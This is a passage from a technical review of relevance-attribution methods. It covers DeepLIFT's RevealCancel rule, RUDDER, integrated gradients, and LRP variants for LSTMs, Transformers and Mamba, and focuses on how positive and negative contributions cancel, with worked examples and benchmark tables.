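With $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a reference of zero for both, the rectified linear unit receives 1 and −3 and returns zero. The Rescale rule passes nothing through it, so $x_1$ receives the whole output of 1. The RevealCancel rule splits the unit's input into a positive part $\Delta x^+ = 1$ and a negative part $\Delta x^- = -3$. It then averages the effect of adding the positive part before and after the negative one:

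$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

where $x^0$ is the unit's weighted sum at the reference. Alone, the positive part raises the unit from 0 to 1. After the negative part it has no effect, so the average is 0.5. The same calculation gives the negative part −0.5. The unit's output is subtracted, so $x_1$ ends with $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and $x_2$ with 0.5. This is the same even split that the Shapley–Shubik method gave for these numbers.

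Within each part, all contributions have the same sign, so the rule never divides by a sum in which they cancel. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* compares this separation with the alpha-beta rule. However, RevealCancel calculates how much each side receives from the activation function, while the alpha-beta rule fixes the ratio between the two sides in advance. According to *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021), RevealCancel differs from Rescale mainly in how it distributes interactions between positive and negative inputs. RevealCancel first splits these interactions equally between the two groups.

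Shrikumar and colleagues tested RevealCancel on a digit classifier with 99.2 percent accuracy. In 1,000 images of a digit, they used each method's scores to choose up to 20 percent of the pixels to erase, aiming to turn the digit into a different one. RevealCancel shifted the classifier's output towards the target digit more than the other backpropagation methods did. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input.

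Tests on simulated DNA included a task of detecting whether two patterns were both present. In these tests, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave a clear instance of a pattern a score of zero or below, but RevealCancel never did. RevealCancel was noisier when applied in every layer, however, because a unit that stays off may have received only noise, and the rule assigns scores to that noise. Using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the dense layer gave cleaner scores.

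DeepLIFT also passed the tests of Sixt and colleagues. Under its rule for weighted sums, positive relevance can become negative when it passes through a negative weight, and negative relevance can become positive. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods.

The 2017 work left open how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks. The version that Poerner and colleagues later tested on LSTMs treats gates as weights, so it also assigns no relevance to an event that acts only through a gate.

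### Measuring activations from their minimum

*RUDDER* suggests another way to keep contributions positive. It replaces each activation $a_i$ in the propagation rule by its distance from the lowest value that the unit takes across samples or time steps:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij}\,(a_i - a_i^{\min})}{\sum_k w_{kj}\,(a_k - a_k^{\min})}\,R_j.$$

Measuring each activation from its minimum makes it non-negative, which removes cancellation caused by negative activations but can worsen cancellation caused by negative weights. Suppose two tanh units, whose minimum is −1, have values 0.8 and −0.7 and weights of 1. The shift changes their contributions from 0.8 and −0.7 to 1.8 and 0.3, and their shares from 8 and −7 to 0.86 and 0.14. If the values are instead 0.8 and 0.7 and the second weight is −1, the original contributions and shares are the same, but the shifted contributions are 1.8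 and −1.7, and the shares grow to 18 and −17.

The gates in an LSTM's memory act as positive weights, so the shift works as intended there. In the earlier example, input gates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 and cell inputs of 0.8, −0.2 and −0.7 gave shares of 12.0, −1.7 and −9.3. Measuring the cell inputs from −1 and dividing the whole memory at once changes the shares to 0.72, 0.18 and 0.11. This imitates a positive-input cell without retraining, but it also reproduces the drift. A step with a cell input of zero now receives relevance even though it stores nothing.

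*RUDDER* prefers this version to two others it lists. One measures activations from their mean, which can leave negative contributions even when all weights are positive. The other scores an input by how much the unit's activation would change without it. For a rectified linear unit with contributions 10 and −9, removing the first changes the output by 1 and removing the second changes it by −9. These changes add up to −8, so dividing each by the total gives the supporting input −0.125 and the opposing input 1.125.

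### Methods without the division

Integrated gradients and differences between successive predictions never divide by a sum of contributions, so a sum near zero cannot inflate their scores. If the inputs simply add up, both methods return the signed terms. For the memory with terms 0.9, −0.8, 0.05 and −0.1, a linear output and fixed gates, the scores are those four numbers. In such a sum, the scores show the cancellation accurately but do not remove it.

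They differ when an activation function hides one side. The table shows a rectified linear unit with two inputs and a reference of zero. For LRP, the relevance equals the unit's output.

| Method | Contributions 10 and −9, output 1 | Contributions 9 and −10, output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, proportional rule | 10, −9 | 0, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10, −9 | 0, 0 |
| Successive differences, positive input first | 10, −9 | 9, −9 |
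| Successive differences, negative input first | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| RevealCancel | 5.5, −4.5 | 4.5, −4.5 |

Integrated gradients misses the suppressed evidence in the right column because the unit is off along the entire path from zero. The result depends on the baseline, which is where the path starts. If the baseline contains the 9, the second input lowers the output from 9 to 0 and receives −9. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, lists this sensitivity to the baseline as a typical failure of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and traces it to analyses that don't state their choice of baseline.

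The other drawback of integrated gradients is that it needs many gradient evaluations, though Shrikumar and colleagues got comparable results with 5 and 10 intervals on the digit classifier. In reward redistribution, according to *RUDDER*, noise from later steps can make the new rewards vary even more than the original ones.

Successive differences give one score per step rather than one per feature, and the table shows that these scores depend on order. A step receives credit for the change it causes given the earlier steps, so suppression is visible only if the suppressed evidence comes first. RevealCancel averages the scores from the two orders.

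They also need good predictions after every step. A network trained only on complete sequences may need further training to provide them, so this remedy sometimes requires changing the network.

Good intermediate predictions change what the scores mean. *RUDDER* shows that, with an ideal predictor, each difference between successive predictions is the change in the expected final result. Suppose a gain of 0.9 is always followed by a loss of 0.8. An ideal predictor expects the loss as soon as the gain occurs, so the first step scores 0.1 and the second scores zero. These scores are useful rewards for an agent because the second step doesn't change the expected result, but they don't show that the memory stored 0.9 and then −0.8.

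## Does cancellation also affect relevance propagation in Transformers and state-space models?

Positive and negative contributions also cancel in Transformers and state-space models, and in more places than in an LSTM. But when researchers extended LRP to these models, most of the failures they found had other causes. Relevance vanished in normalization layers, doubled at products, or exploded at units with values close to zero. The repairs change the propagation rules without changing the trained models. As before, worked numbers without a named source are calculated from the formulas.

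### Where signed terms meet

A Transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector, which it updates in a series of layers. In an attention layer, tokens take in information from each other. The layer computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ from every token, all of them vectors with $d$ entries. It then compares queries with keys and mixes the values:

$$\ell_{tj} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{tj} = \frac{e^{\ell_{tj}}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_{tk}}}, \qquad u_t = \sum_j p_{tj}\,v_j.$$

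The middle step, softmax, turns the matching scores $\ell_{tj}$ into positive weights that add up to 1. The values can be positive or negative, so values from different tokens can cancel in the output $u_t$. Each matching score is also a sum of signed products.

The model adds $u_t$ to the token's existing vector. This residual sum grows from layer to layer, and a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation. Llama models use a simpler version that skips the subtraction.

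Feed-forward layers process each token separately. In LLaMA 2 and some other models they contain a gate:

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 x)\odot W_2 x, \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(n) = n\,\sigma(n).$$

Unlike an LSTM gate, SiLU can be slightly negative and has no upper limit, so both factors in the product affect its sign and size.

### Relevance that vanishes in normalization

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP on a Transformer to score attention heads, the parallel attention computations in a layer. It stopped propagating relevance at the heads, so the input words received no scores. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, propagated relevance to the inputs. They started from gradient × input, checked whether each component conserves relevance, and found that attention and normalization do not.

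Normalization loses nearly everything. If $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the layer's inputs and $\eta$ is a small constant that keeps the divisor away from zero, gradient × input gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\eta}{\mathrm{Var}+\eta}\,\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $x_i$ are the inputs and $y_i$ the outputs. With a variance of 1 and the common setting $\eta = 10^{-6}$, about a millionth of the relevance gets through. The scores of gradient × input add up to the effect of scaling all inputs by the same factor, and normalization divides that factor out again.

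Attention breaks conservation because each token affects the output in two ways, through its value and through the attention weights. Gradient × input includes both effects, and the resulting conservation error depends on how strongly the matching scores and the inputs vary together. Some heads can therefore receive too much relevance and others too little.

Ali and colleagues repaired both components by holding part of the calculation constant during the backward pass. In attention they hold the weights constant, so the epsilon rule applies to the values as in any weighted sum:

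$$R(v_j) = \sum_t \frac{p_{tj}\,v_j}{\sum_k p_{tk}\,v_k}\,R(u_t).$$

This formula applies to each entry of the vectors separately. Queries and keys receive no relevance. Ali and colleagues point out that the same strategy had worked for LSTMs, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* identifies it as the signal-take-all rule. In normalization, Ali and colleagues hold the divisor constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean, and that is linear.

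They tested the repairs by starting with a sentence of "unknown" tokens and restoring the real tokens in order of relevance. If the attribution is good, the probability of the correct class rises quickly. In a second test, they removed the tokens with the smallest absolute relevance first, which should change the output as little as possible. The table gives the results for film review sentences.

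| Method | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 2.10 |
| Attention repaired | 0.855 | 2.02 |
| Normalization repaired | 0.907 | 1.78 |
| Both repaired | 0.908 | 1.56 |

The combination was best on all nine datasets in both tests. Most of the gain came from normalization, where opposite signs had not caused the original loss.

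### Why small sums need not inflate the scores

Subtracting the mean creates near-cancellation. In a vector with entries 4.1, 2 and 5.9, the mean is 4, so the first entry becomes 0.1. The three original entries contribute 2.73, −0.67 and −1.97 to this result. If it had a relevance of 1, the epsilon rule would pass 27.3, −6.7 and −19.7 down to them.

But the relevance of such a unit normally shrinks along with its value, as in the memory of a standard LSTM. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves that these propagation rules are equivalent to gradient × input with some factors held constant, so every unit's relevance is its value times a modified derivative. If that derivative is 2, the unit in the example has a relevance of 0.2 and passes down 5.5, −1.3 and −3.9. With the same derivative, these amounts would not blow up if the sum were closer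 to zero.

When relevance passes through the SiLU activation function unchanged, the implied derivative is $\mathrm{SiLU}(n)/n = \sigma(n)$, which always lies between 0 and 1. A SiLU gate can therefore receive relevance without the instability of an LSTM's sigmoid gates.

The modified gradient is also faster to compute than explicit rules. For AttnLRP, an LRP variant that also assigns relevance to the attention weights, the modified gradient was almost twice as fast on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same form of LRP to find which variables a forecasting Transformer relies on.

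### Relevance for the attention weights

If attention weights are treated as constants, a token gets no relevance for changing where the model attends. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) therefore divide the relevance of each product $p_{tj}v_j$ equally between the weight and the value. They derive this split from the Shapley–Shubik method, with a baseline of zero for both factors. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that it resembles the equal split for customized LSTMs.

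Relevance that reaches a weight must continue through softmax. Some earlier methods passed it on unchanged. Others used a linear approximation and spread its constant part equally over the inputs. Both choices conserve relevance, but they can assign a substantial amount to a matching score of almost zero. Achtibat and colleagues use

$$R(\ell_{tj}) = \ell_{tj}\Big(R(p_{tj}) - p_{tj}\sum_k R(p_{tk})\Big).$$

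The factor $\ell_{tj}$ at the front ensures that a matching score of zero receives nothing. Suppose a query and a key give the products 3 and −2.99, so the matching score is 0.01, and the only other token has a matching score of 1. If the two attention weights have relevance 0.6 and 0.2, passing relevance on unchanged gives the two products 180 and −179.4. The softmax rule gives them about 1.15 and −1.15. (Both results leave out the later equal split between query and key.)

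Achtibat and colleagues saw this explosion in LLaMA 2-7b. They asked the model how high a 1922 expedition had climbed on Mount Everest and computed how relevant each input token was to the first digit it produced after "8,". All scores were between −4 and 4 with AttnLRP or constant weights, but they reached about $\pm 10^{15}$ with the two older treatments of softmax, and those maps looked like random noise. The explosion comes from the same mismatch between relevance and value that makes cancellation harmful in an LSTM.

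The softmax rule does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss of relevance by comparing it to the effect of a bias, since softmax returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They also warn against leaving such constant parts out of the denominator, which can reverse the signs of the relevance scores. For example, if the input contributions sum to −0.2 and the constant part is 0.7, the output is 0.5. Dividing by −0.2 instead of 0.5 gives every input's score the wrong sign.

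The two approaches treat each component as follows. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gated feed-forward layers, so the middle column's rule for these layers is an extension by Achtibat and colleagues.

| Component | Constant weights | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Residual sum | Epsilon rule | Epsilon rule |
| Weights times values | All to the values | Half to each |
| Softmax | Receives nothing | Softmax rule above |
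| Normalization | Divisor constant | Divisor constant |
| Gated feed-forward layer | Gate constant | Half to each factor |

Achtibat and colleagues then replaced the constant-weight rules with their own, one component at a time. They tested LLaMA 2 on next-word prediction on Wikipedia, removing tokens in order of relevance, once from the least relevant and once from the most relevant, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. For Mixtral 8x7b, which routes each token to a few of several feed-forward "experts", they checked how often the most relevant token in a passage was part of the correct answer.

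| Rules | LLaMA 2: area between curves | Mixtral: answer found |
|---|---|---|
| Constant weights throughout | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP in attention | 9.49 | 70% |
| Also in gated feed-forward layers | 10.93 | 78% |
| Also in the routing layers | – | 96% |

The gain was only from 90 to 94 percent in Flan-T5-XL, which has no gated layers of this kind according to the study. Giving relevance to both factors of a product seems to matter more in models that rely more on products.

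### State-space models

A state-space model carries a memory from step to step, as an LSTM does. In the Mamba architecture, the state $s_t$ and the output $y_t$ are

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t.$$

The matrices $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the input, so what the state keeps can vary with the input. The state is a sum of terms that can be positive or negative. Each Mamba block then multiplies the output by a SiLU gate that it computes from the same input.

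Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, repeated the search for broken conservation in Mamba and found three causes. The SiLU activation adds or removes relevance because gradient × input also includes the slope of its sigmoid. The state update has a similar error because its matrices depend on the input. The output gate doubles the relevance because each of the two factors it multiplies receives the full amount.

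For the first two problems, they hold the sigmoid and the matrices constant. With a single state entry, the state then divides its relevance in proportion to its two terms:

$$R(s_{t-1}) \leftarrow \frac{A_t s_{t-1}}{A_t s_{t-1}+B_t x_t}\,R(s_t), \qquad R(x_t) \leftarrow \frac{B_t x_t}{A_t s_{t-1}+B_t x_t}\,R(s_t).$$

This is the proportional rule with a signed denominator, as in the memory of a standard LSTM. In practice, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use the modified gradient, which avoids the division. At the output gate, they assign half of the relevance to each factor.

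They tested what happens without each repair, again using the area between two removal curves. The language model classified film review sentences, and the vision model, Vision Mamba, classified photographs.

| Version | Film reviews | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All three repairs | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| SiLU not repaired | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Output gate not repaired | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Output gate held constant | 1.577 | 3.592 |
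| State update not repaired | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Holding the output gate constant conserves relevance but did worse than leaving the doubling in place, so conservation alone does not identify the right product rule. The equal split works well at this gate, although it was no better than random deletion on a standard LSTM. The state update needs a different rule, one that assigns no relevance to the controlling matrices.

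The method also shows how far back in a text the model draws information from. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a small Mamba model continue 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Most of the highly relevant tokens were among the last few, but some were spread throughout the text. In one example, the model gave 1972 as an album's release year, and the relevant tokens included dates from much earlier in the text.

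### Damping the opposing contributions

The gamma rule is a more direct test of cancellation because it weakens contributions that oppose a unit's sum. Achtibat et al. and Rezaei Jafari et al. both use a generalized version that enlarges positive contributions when the sum is positive and negative ones when it is negative. This shrinks the factors in the earlier example, where the ordinary gamma rule with $\gamma = 0.1$ turned contributions of 9 and −10 into factors of −99 and 100. The generalized rule changes the −10 to −11, so the sum is −2 and the factors are −4.5 and 5.5.

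In a vision Transformer with attention weights treated as constant, switching from the epsilon rule to the gamma rule more than doubled the faithfulness score of Achtibat and colleagues, from 2.53 to 6.06. AttnLRP scored only slightly higher, at 6.19. In Vision Mamba, using the gamma rule only in the convolution layers raised the score from 4.684 to 4.715, but using it in the linear layers as well lowered it to 4.196.

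Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise in the attributions of language models, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found no clear improvement from using the gamma rule on them. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the noise in vision models to gradients that become erratic in deep networks, and suggest that language models may be more robust because text is discrete. The improvement on images is therefore consistent with harmful cancellation, but does not show that cancellation, rather than another source of noise, was the problem.

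### Which rule is better?

Later comparisons have reached different conclusions about whether the attention weights should receive relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* tested both approaches on about 29,000 sentences in which a noun that differs in number from the subject stands between the subject and the verb. It explained the difference between the model's scores for the singular and plural verb. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for which the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. ALTI-Logit, another method in the comparison, splits the final residual sum into what each layer added.

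| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant weights | 68.8 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 88.4 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 86.7 | 69.0 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 36.5 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly better than constant weights on Llama but slightly worse on GPT-2. Results were similar for larger models from the same families, and the study could not explain the difference.

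*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) objects to the equal split on theoretical grounds, because the scores can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, if a network computes $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ by multiplying the first two numbers first, the split gives them 6 each and the third number 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one factor to zero changes the output by 24. Treating the whole product as one operation would give each factor 8, but attention networks normally multiply in stages.

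You et al. confirmed the problem on two networks without softmax that computed the same function in different orders. The two networks' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. The researchers then compared attributions on BERT with the effect of masking each token. For short film review sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for constant weights. For longer reviews, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26, respectively. Constant weights helped most in the middle and later layers.

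You et al. rescale the scores of each text to add up to 1, which may distort their comparison. Dividing by a positive total leaves a correlation unchanged, but if the scores nearly cancel and the total is slightly negative, the division reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation. A method that often produces negative totals could therefore get a misleadingly low average correlation.

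LRP is also useful for studying components inside a model. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect, which takes one run per component. *RelP* (2025) approximates these effects with LRP instead of ordinary gradients. In tests on eight language models with up to seven billion parameters, it was more accurate than the gradient-based approximation, particularly for the residual sum and the outputs of feed-forward layers.

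### Signs in the final scores

As in the film review LSTM, positive and negative relevance can cancel when a token's score is the sum of the relevance over all entries of its vector. This vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 3,072 in Llama-3.2-3B.

In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) add up only the positive scores. They focus mainly on each token's position, which earlier LRP methods for Transformers ignored. Some models add a position vector to the token's embedding, so leaving out that vector's share of the relevance breaks conservation. The epsilon rule can divide relevance between the two vectors. Other models encode position by rotating queries and keys, and for these Bakish and colleagues assign relevance to the rotation in every layer. Their method outperformed AttnLRP on text and images.

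Keeping only positive scores prevents cancellation but removes evidence against the output. A token with entries of 0.8 and −0.9 scores 0.8, although its net relevance is −0.1. The token scores also no longer add up to the output, even though the propagation rules conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues had criticized an attention-based method for the same inability to represent counteracting evidence.

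*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* prevents cancellation between samples by taking the absolute value of each variable's relevance before averaging, so a variable that raises some forecasts and lowers others still gets a high score. This suits a search for influential variables, but the average no longer shows the direction of the influence.

Even the sign of a single token's score can be hard to interpret. One metric in the subject–verb study was based on the assumption that the subject should have positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. Random scores meet this condition for half of the tokens. The two LRP variants met it for only 24 to 45 percent of tokens in the three models above, so many tokens other than the subject had positive relevance. The study concluded that this assumption was wrong, since the same attributions often ranked the subject near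 the top.

### Changing the architecture

Ali, Achtibat, Rezaei Jafari, Bakish and their colleagues all propose methods for explaining existing models. Bakish and colleagues state that theirs requires no changes to the Transformer. None of the four groups trains a model whose layers add only positive amounts, or tests any other counterpart of the positive-input cell.

Evidence on newer relatives of the LSTM is also scarce. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* mentions xLSTM, a 2024 extension of the LSTM whose authors include Hochreiter, but only as a model its benchmark could be extended to. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to work for other gated models, such as the recurrent network RWKV, but their experiments cover only Mamba. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) could make testing other architectures easier because it applies LRP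 to the individual operations that software records for computing gradients, so each architecture does not need a separate implementation.
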